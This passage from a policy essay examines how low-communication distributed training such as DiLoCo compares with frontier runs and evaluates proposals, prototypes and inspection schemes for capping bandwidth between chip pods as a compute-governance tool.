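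The reported connection speeds, 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, are also puzzling. By the compression figures, each group's update is about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them over one connection would take ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The figures would fit if the limit applied to each of a group's eight GPUs, giving the group 4 gigabits per second in total. Even that total is one hundredth of what an H100 cluster typically provides for a single GPU.

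### How far these runs are from the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations. DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3 model, both from 2024, took about 7 times and 80 times as many, respectively. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold every year from 2010 to 2024. If that growth continued, the largest runs of 2026 would use well over a thousand times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

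Even academic projects with one good cluster can use more computation than Covenant-72B did. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a mixture-of-experts model in August 2026. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives the model's size as 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. According to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), the plan calls for about 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations over three months on eleven GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 792 GPUs in total. That is nearly six times as much computation as Covenant-72B used.

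Training runs over the internet are growing, but not obviously faster than frontier runs. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 about 15 months earlier, which is growth of roughly fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one well-funded project could change it.

Matching Llama 3 in the time Covenant-72B took would require about 80 times as many chips of the same kind. The organisers could recruit more than 1,300 groups of eight GPUs, far more than anyone has shown DiLoCo to work well with, or they could keep to 17 groups and give each one 640 GPUs. Each group would then fill 80 ordinary servers and need a fast scale-out network to connect them, which DiLoCo was meant to make unnecessary.

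Two methods from 2026 address other weaknesses. The method in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) has each participant train only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so no group has to hold the whole model. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. GASLoC, from *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026), replaces the average over all groups with exchanges between a few groups at a time, so one slow connection does not delay everyone. It performed about as well as DiLoCo when the groups took several steps between exchanges. Both methods would make it easier to train with many small participants, if they also work for much larger models.

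### Linked data centres, volunteers and ordinary switches

People often use "distributed training" to mean quite different things. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across several of their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. Clusters with ordinary switches are a third case, and the most important one for interconnect controls.

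Companies link data centres mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

Such a company still fills every site with fast switches, then buys more equipment to link the sites. Juniper's *Training over 50km 800GE links with PTX routers* (2025) reports a test over 50 kilometres with up to 800 Gb/s in each direction. Nvidia sells a version of its Ethernet line for the same purpose, according to its *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric*. Both companies have products to promote, but those products show that linked sites create more business for network suppliers, so linking sites would not weaken a supply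 chokepoint.

A company with fibre this fast may not need DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth two or more sites need between them to keep their chips computing 95% of the time.

| Model | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, *H* = 100 | DiLoCo, *H* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 324 Gb/s | 34 Gb/s | 13 Gb/s |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 687 Gb/s | 72 Gb/s | 28 Gb/s |

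Ordinary training of either model would, in theory, fit within 800 Gb/s. The simulation assumes steps of 20 to 26 seconds, and a larger cluster that finished each step sooner would need proportionately more bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3 needs about twice as much bandwidth as the other model because it has more parameters to send but does less computing with each. In this simulation, DiLoCo cuts the required bandwidth only tenfold at *H* = 100, largely because plain DiLoCo makes the chips wait during each exchange, while ordinary training does much of its communication during computing.

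Training across linked sites weakens rules based on the size of a single data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Inspectors would then have to watch smaller sites, a problem that has little to do with who sells the switches.

Training by volunteers over the internet needs no special network between groups, so a ban on switches would not affect it. But each participant in Covenant-72B had at least one server with eight of Nvidia's best chips, connected by NVLink, so a control on AI chips would affect them. At their present scale, such volunteer efforts cannot replace a frontier cluster.

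*Ordinary switches.* A company that owns thousands of AI chips but can't buy the fastest switches is in a much better position than a group of volunteers. Its chips are identical and sit in one building, its own engineers run them, and it can lay as many slower cables as it likes. It also doesn't need *H* to be as high as 500. With an ordinary 100 Gb/s link between the two servers in the earlier example, exchanging updates every 10 steps would cut the chips' idle time from about 29% to under 4%.

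A supply chokepoint is weakest when training can manage with less communication, because the buyer can replace the withheld equipment with cheaper equipment and published software. Engineers already work around networks that do not suit their models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model of about a trillion parameters on shared European machines, where interconnect was one of the bottlenecks. But public supercomputers often have good networks, so the paper is better evidence of what software can do than of how little hardware is enough.

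### Will interconnect controls become obsolete?

Optimists think the remaining obstacles are engineering problems. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker", even though internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre. The company works on decentralised training, so it has a stake in the answer, but results since 2023 support its view. In under three years, the largest published DiLoCo-style run grew from 400 million parameters to 72 billion, while compression also improved.

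AI laboratories also have their own reasons to move less data between chips. Epoch AI estimates that this data movement will start to limit training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ calculations, roughly 500 times what Llama 3 used, and that much larger batches might overcome the limit. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, so research on it, much of which is public, will probably continue whatever governments do about switches.

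Sceptics reply that none of this has produced a frontier model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that chips normally synchronise several times a second, which makes them hard to spread out. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) treats training over the internet separately from the linked gigawatt sites that the largest companies are building. The usual objections concern quality, memory and reliability, and some are stronger than others.

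The loss of quality is small for two to four groups. It could matter for dozens, but no one has published results for that many groups training a model anywhere near the frontier.

Memory is a problem mainly because each group must hold the whole model. DiLoCo adds 66% to the memory that ordinary training needs for parameters and optimiser data, but Douillard and colleagues calculate that moving most of the extra data to the main processor's memory would cut this overhead to about 2% for a model with 100 billion parameters. Holding the model is harder to avoid. The largest Llama 3 model would fill 36 B200 chips with 180 GB each before the group had stored any intermediate results.

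Reliability depends on who owns the chips. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 groups submitted updates in each round but only 16.9 had theirs used, so almost a third of submissions went unused. The organisers deliberately kept some groups in reserve and rejected updates that looked faulty or dishonest. They also had to lengthen the training schedule when fewer groups than expected took part. A company with its own cluster would avoid most of these problems. DiLoCo might even make its training more reliable, because a failure in one group doesn't have to stop the others.

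Frontier laboratories still buy fast networks, but this is limited evidence that they need them. They can get the equipment, and it adds only modestly to the price of a cluster, so they have little reason to accept even a 6% penalty. A company banned from buying it would be choosing between low-communication training and no training at all.

How well that company did would depend on the largest group of GPUs it could build. If it had 16,384 GPUs and 64-port switches, which a Chinese chip can already support, it could make eight groups of 2,048. Researchers have tested training with eight groups, though only on small models. Without scale-out switches, the company would have about 228 separate racks of 72 GPUs, and nobody has published a way to train a frontier model on a cluster divided like that. To be effective, a limit on links between chips would therefore have to keep the groups small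 as well as slow the traffic between them. Researchers have already built a prototype to test DiLoCo against such a limit.

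## Proposals to cap the links between chips

A government could let a company own thousands of AI chips but make it very hard to train a frontier model on them by limiting the traffic between small groups of chips, called pods. Such proposals allow full speed inside a pod, which is large enough to run a finished model, but very little data between pods. The American rule of 2022 did the reverse by slowing the links inside a server without restricting the network between servers.

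### Where the limit could sit

Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed the first such cap, called a fixed set, in January 2024. The manufacturer assembles AI chips into a pod, and each chip can exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in that pod. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which reproduces RAND's summary, the researchers wanted technical features that would exempt chips from export controls that otherwise applied to them. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* later proposed making such features a condition of export, with regular reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security on whether the chips still complied.

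The chips in a fixed set, or pod, must be able to recognise one another and detect tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a hardware root of trust, a protected component that verifies the rest of the system. A chip that detected altered firmware or an unauthorised addition to its pod would stop working. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, which complicates this because a pod has to accept genuine replacements without also accepting extra chips.

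A more flexible proposal is an adjustable cap. Every chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator would set the maximum number of chips that may work together, and could raise it for a company that has permission to train a large model. If the regulator lowered the number, the chips would automatically restrict or shut down their connections.

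Such a cap has to apply to the whole group of chips, not just to each chip's direct partners, because in ring averaging, for example, a chip exchanges data only with its neighbours, however large the ring is. But adapters and switches have information only about the devices they connect to directly. Cluster-management software covers the whole cluster, but the owner runs it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting all the data that leaves a chip and controlling who gets the keys. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt the data it exchanges with the rest of the server, but NVLink would probably need similar hardware.

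Scher and Thiergart put the limit in the network equipment instead, so that it works with chips companies already own. A device at the edge of each pod has a physical switch with two positions, one for normal speed (such as 400 Gb/s) and one for about 1 Mb/s. Inspectors check the switch's position on random visits and through security cameras.

| Version | Who installs the limit | Who checks it | Works with existing chips |
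|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | The chipmaker | Mainly the chips themselves | No |
| Adjustable cap | The chipmaker, with a regulator authorising changes | The chips, by verifying one another | Only if they have suitable security features |
| Network equipment | The data-centre owner | Inspectors, with cameras | Yes |

Governments would have to make any of these compulsory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes regulators setting a maximum cluster size or link speed, requiring chipmakers to produce hardware that stays within it, and certifying data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect limits on a data centre's cables and layout to come sooner than limits inside chips, but to be less robust.

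### The Llama calculation

Scher and Thiergart work out a possible limit for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. They set the pod size at 128 chips because Meta did most of the initial training with each copy of the model spread over 128 H100s.

In ordinary data-parallel training, each pod sends its gradient and receives the average once per step, about every 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 810 GB, so each pod needs 810 / 6.2 ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

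Serving the finished model needs far less bandwidth. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens per second, which suggests a pod of 128 could read about 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any of them. The pod therefore has to receive 40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s. It writes more slowly than it reads, so its replies need only about 17 KB/s.

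By this estimate, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, because users send and receive only text, which is very small compared with a gradient.

Low-communication training narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart allow for a company that sends 100 times less data per exchange and exchanges it 100 times less often, a combined reduction of 10,000 times. Each pod then sends 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They base the first reduction on a compression method that other researchers had tested in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and the second on DiLoCo. They acknowledge that multiplying the two reductions is rough, but it is generous to the company. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind over the internet, compressed its updates about 73-fold compared with 16-bit numbers and exchanged them every 30 steps, a combined reduction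 of about 2,200 times.

The proposed limit is 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction. This is about 50% more than the pod needs for inference and about a hundredth of what the low-communication run needs.

### How much a cap slows training

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose a pod trains for *H* steps of *t* seconds each and then has to send *S* bytes through a cap of *B* bytes per second. Computing takes *H* × *t* seconds and the exchange takes *S*/*B*. If the pod can compute and communicate at the same time, each round lasts as long as the slower of the two. Under a tight cap, that is the exchange, so

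slowdown ≈ *S* / (*B* × *H* × *t*).

A result below 1 means the cap does not slow training. If the chips have to wait during the exchange, the slowdown is larger by 1, which hardly matters under a tight cap.

For Scher and Thiergart's example, the rule gives 8.1 billion / (125,000 × 100 × 6.2) ≈ 105, so a training run that normally took three months would take about 26 years. The next table applies the rule to the same model and cap with other values of *S* and *H*.

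| Training method | *S* | *H* | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 810 GB | 1 | About 1 million |
| Exchange every 100 steps, no compression | 810 GB | 100 | About 10,000 |
| Covenant-72B's compression and schedule | 11 GB | 30 | About 480 |
| Scher and Thiergart's assumption | 8.1 GB | 100 | About 105 |
| The same compression, every 500 steps | 8.1 GB | 500 | About 21 |
| Ten times more compression, every 500 steps | 0.81 GB | 500 | About 2 |

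Halving *S* or doubling *H* halves the slowdown. A cap of 1 Mb/s would therefore stop every method that researchers have shown to work on a large model, but only a further 50-fold improvement on Scher and Thiergart's assumption would be needed for the method in the last row to work under the cap. The rule also leaves out two drawbacks for the company: models learn somewhat less well when groups exchange updates rarely, and in a run like Covenant-72B each group has to download the other groups' updates as well as send its own.

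A company could instead use pipeline parallelism, with pods passing intermediate results to one another. Scher and Thiergart consider an unusually narrow model that represents each token with 5,000 numbers between layers. At two bytes per number, a cap of 125 KB/s lets through 12.5 tokens per second. Even if the company compressed the data 100-fold, it would process only 1,250 tokens per second, compared with about 2.6 million when Meta trained Llama. They note that sparser model designs might compress these results much further.

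### Two prototypes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s. An ordinary 100 Gb/s Ethernet link connected the servers. Scher supervised the project, so the test was not independent.

Under one proposal, an outside auditor proposes a limit and supplies a monitoring program, which the chip owner installs on every server. The program reports how much data crosses the links, and a central server raises an alert when traffic exceeds the limit. The owner must attest that the program covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the figures.

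Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran several kinds of work and compared the traffic between the servers.

| Work | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training, exchanging updates every 500 steps | None most of the time, with bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Answering text requests | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
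| Generating short videos | Less than for images, with longer gaps between bursts |

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected its bursts because they were far above the alert level of 1 MB/s. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would also have been a serious obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange for the 8-billion-parameter model would be 16 GB and take almost four and a half hours.

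This result shows that exchanging updates less often is not enough to escape such a limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, so the result does not cover a company that also compresses the updates. Their models were also small. A larger model has a larger gradient, which is easier to detect, but a production cluster combines several ways of dividing a model and runs many more kinds of work.

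The researchers call the measurements "trivially spoofable" because the software runs on the owner's machines. The monitor also watched only the channels the experiments used, and it took a reading every 15 seconds, which can miss a short burst. To help catch such bursts, they added an alert for transfers of more than 2 GB in an hour. They think the scheme could still build confidence within one country, where companies may be less determined to cheat than a foreign government would be. They estimate that installing it would take a few weeks of engineering work.

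In 2026 Amodo Design, which develops verification hardware, built a prototype that limits traffic rather than only reporting it. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it works at the level of a tray, a drawer of chips in a rack. It uses data processing units (DPUs), which are programmable network processors with their own memory. A DPU sits between the network and the server's main processor, so it can hold back traffic without relying on software running on that processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take Amodo's success as further evidence that interconnect limits are practical.

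A device that enforces a cap only has to count data and delay it, which takes little processing compared with other ways of checking traffic. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports a separate test in which the company computed a short fingerprint of every packet on a link. Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, using its built-in encryption hardware, reached about 162 Gb/s against a target of 400 Gb/s.

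### What a cap would cost a company that serves models

At 125 KB/s, the 810 GB Llama model would take 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart would let the owner switch a pod to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A company might use that time to exchange gradients instead, but at 6.2 seconds per step, its pods would go almost 28,000 steps between exchanges. The original DiLoCo experiments tested no more than 2,000 steps between exchanges, and quality had already fallen somewhat at 1,000. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the company first put the model on a server the auditor trusts, so that the auditor can confirm it may be loaded. They also point out that loading, unlike training, sends data in only one direction.

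Because chips have become faster, inference already needs more bandwidth than Scher and Thiergart assumed in 2024. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that recent chips can each handle up to roughly 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, a pod of 72 chips needs 1.4 MB/s (about 11.5 Mb/s), which is about 17 times the earlier figure, for a smaller pod. This is slightly more than the 1–10 Mb/s they propose as a default limit.

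Loosening the cap to allow inference also leaves more bandwidth for training. The assumption here is that ordinary training of this model exchanges 1.34 TB in each direction every 10 seconds, or 134 GB/s. With Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold reduction, the run would need 13.4 MB/s. A cap just high enough for inference would slow that run only about ninefold, rather than a hundredfold. The 10-second step is a rough guess, and faster chips would shorten it, again widening the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference. But a regulator would clearly have to reset the limit with each generation of chips.

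Scher and Thiergart worried that a limit suited to text would block services that produce images or video. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that this was less of a concern than it seemed, because all traffic in their tests stayed under 1 MB/s. But their image generator handled only one request every two seconds, and its traffic still peaked at more than five times Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s. A busy pod that serves images would need a higher cap or separate supervision.

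AI agents return to the same long conversation many times. To avoid processing it again each time, operators store the model's intermediate results, called a KV cache, and reload them when the agent continues. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard Nvidia server design with a storage adapter of up to 400 Gb/s, which carries these caches among other data. Under a tight cap, an operator would have to keep the caches inside the pod or recompute them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this kind of inference.

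Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a 2026 design that tries to leave room for all this. Each pod is one rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs with a cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s), a thousand times looser than Scher and Thiergart's. Lucid Computing calculates that a fully used rack would need 5–6 MB/s for text and up to 60 MB/s for work with many images, even when users resend the whole conversation with each request.

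At 1 Gb/s, the cap alone would not slow the low-communication Llama run, because the rule gives a slowdown of about 0.1. Lucid Computing relies instead on keeping pods too small for the models it wants to prevent. It assumes that today's largest models have about 6 trillion parameters and considers a company that secretly trains one ten times that size. One copy of that model, with everything training requires, would fill the memory of 36 to 71 racks, which would have to exchange intermediate results constantly through the cap. A router would also send each request to a random pod, making it harder for the pods to pass those results on in order.

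Lucid Computing estimates that these measures would slow such a run at least 350-fold. The estimated slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so a 10 Gb/s cap would reduce it to 35-fold. An AI model produced the underlying calculations, and the company has not yet built the system. The company also accepts that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the current frontier. Its customers would have to move web searches, code execution and similar tools outside the pods, and could no longer use the pods for ordinary fine-tuning or interactive debugging.

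### Training that a cap could miss

All these calculations concern pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and updates all its parameters at every step. Other kinds of training involve much less communication between pods.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever produced good results. Generating the attempts is inference, so separate pods can do most of the computation under a cap. The same is true when a company uses one model to write training data for another. Scher and Thiergart warn that if producing this data came to dominate the cost of training, a cap might not slow training substantially. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point to LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, so pods using it have little data to exchange.

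A cap would still have some effect on reinforcement learning, because pods need the updated model for their attempts to reflect what it has learned. Sending all of Llama's parameters at 1 Mb/s would take another 75 days, though a company could send compressed changes or update the pods less often. Nobody has measured how much a cap would slow this kind of training. Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap in the cap than DiLoCo, because it does not depend on further progress in low-communication methods.

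A cap does not stop a company from training a model that fits within a single pod, and pods are becoming more powerful. By Lucid Computing's figures, a rack of 72 GPUs running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second. At that rate, it could do all the calculations for pre-training DeepSeek-V3, one of the best models of late 2024, in about four and a half months. A frontier model might now take roughly a thousand times the computation of Covenant-72B, which the same rack would need more than 50 years to perform.

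Pods large enough to serve today's biggest models can also train models that were at the frontier two years ago. A regulator could require smaller pods, but they would serve large models less efficiently. Better training methods will also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. A cap can delay the next generation of models, but it is a poor way to stop other developers from matching an older one.

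*Progress in distributed training.* Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that fixed sets will be useful for long, arguing that Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo undermines the premise of the approach. The fixed set originated at RAND, whose *Pooling Europe's compute* concludes that distributed training has "matured rapidly since 2023" and could help Europe combine data centres in different countries.

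The strength of this objection depends on the cap. In the Llama example, even with Streaming DiLoCo's 400-fold cut in traffic, training would be about 2,600 times slower at 1 Mb/s, but only 2.6 times slower at 1 Gb/s and no slower at 10 Gb/s. So Al Ramiah and colleagues are right about caps that only require ordinary, slower cables, which is one of the options they discuss. A cap close to what inference needs has much more margin, although faster inference is reducing it.

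Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that a company could divide a large run into many smaller tasks that each obey the limit. The cap slows these tasks down if they have to share results to produce one model, but it has little effect if they don't, as when many pods generate training data separately. The researchers conclude that governments should use fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit the total computation a company uses. This seems right, because a count of total computation would include the work inside each pod, which a cap on traffic cannot measure.

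### Inspection and withdrawal

A limit in the network equipment works only if the pods have no other way to communicate. Scher and Thiergart's proposal would need regular random inspections, cameras that watch for changes to the cabling, and checks on the supply of approved equipment. They also suggest shielding pods against hidden radio devices. Lucid Computing adds an initial inspection inside the servers. O'Gara and colleagues warn that tampering with a few devices might be enough to connect supposedly separate clusters, so the controls would have to work on almost every device.

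That is a lot of access to ask of a rival government, but the inspectors don't need to see the company's models, code or data. They only need to know how the chips are connected and whether the limit is in place, so Scher and Thiergart consider the method convenient and think it could be ready in less than two years. Limits inside the chip would require fewer visits, but O'Gara and colleagues still list remote checks on a fixed set and protection against tampering as unsolved problems.

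Inspectors would learn more from network taps, which copy the traffic on a link so that an auditor can later rerun part of the work and confirm that it was what the company declared. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that optical taps inside a data centre would add about 0.2–1.5% to its total cost, and expects them to sample the traffic because there is too much to record in full. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on Scher and Thiergart's proposal, among others, but proposes monitoring the data centre's links to the outside world, which are far fewer than the links between pods. An auditor can use taps to distinguish between kinds of work that produce similar readings on a traffic counter, but needs access to a company's confidential data or a secure way to process it. A cap could be in place while governments negotiated that access.

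A government could also leave the agreement, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran. Under their scheme, the owner would only have to flip the switches or replace the equipment to restore the cluster to full speed. They see some benefit in making the limit easy to reverse, since governments may be more willing to sign an agreement they can leave, and regulators can relax the limit if large training runs become safe. Other governments would also see on the cameras that the switches had moved, so they would at least know that the agreement had ended.

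Limits built into chips are harder to reverse, but that also makes mistakes harder to correct. A regulator may set a permanent cap so low that the chips are of little use for the next generation of models, or so high that low-communication training makes the cap ineffective while the chips are still in service. The adjustable cap avoids this problem, but whoever can authorise a change becomes an obvious target for attack. Scher and Thiergart expect even built-in limits to be hard to sustain over decades, because a determined country could make its own chips without them.

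### Whether a cap needs a concentrated supplier

A ban on InfiniBand sales depends on buyers having no alternative. A cap on installed equipment does not, because it limits the data leaving a pod, whoever made the switch. A limit of 1 Mb/s would be equally restrictive on a network from Nvidia, Arista or Huawei.

The equipment that enforces a network cap does not need to come from a dominant supplier either. Lucid Computing would use standard network products, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin needed only software and ordinary Ethernet. Having many suppliers may help, since governments that distrust each other are unlikely to accept a device that only one of them controls. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could make its own device and install it in series with the other's on the same link. Data would then pass no faster than the stricter device allowed, and neither side would have to trust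 the other's manufacturer.

Limits inside the chip depend on the chipmaker. Nvidia's large market share would make a fixed set or an adjustable cap much easier to introduce, and O'Gara and colleagues' encryption scheme would probably depend on what Nvidia adds to NVLink. But rivals' chips and chips already in use would remain unrestricted.

Network caps still depend indirectly on the concentrated chip supply chain, because inspectors must know where the chips are before they can check how they are connected. Scher and Thiergart propose locating chips by tracking them from the factory and by visiting data centres. Once inspectors have found a cluster, the cap works the same way whether Nvidia or Huawei made the chips, as long as the owner's government lets the inspectors in.
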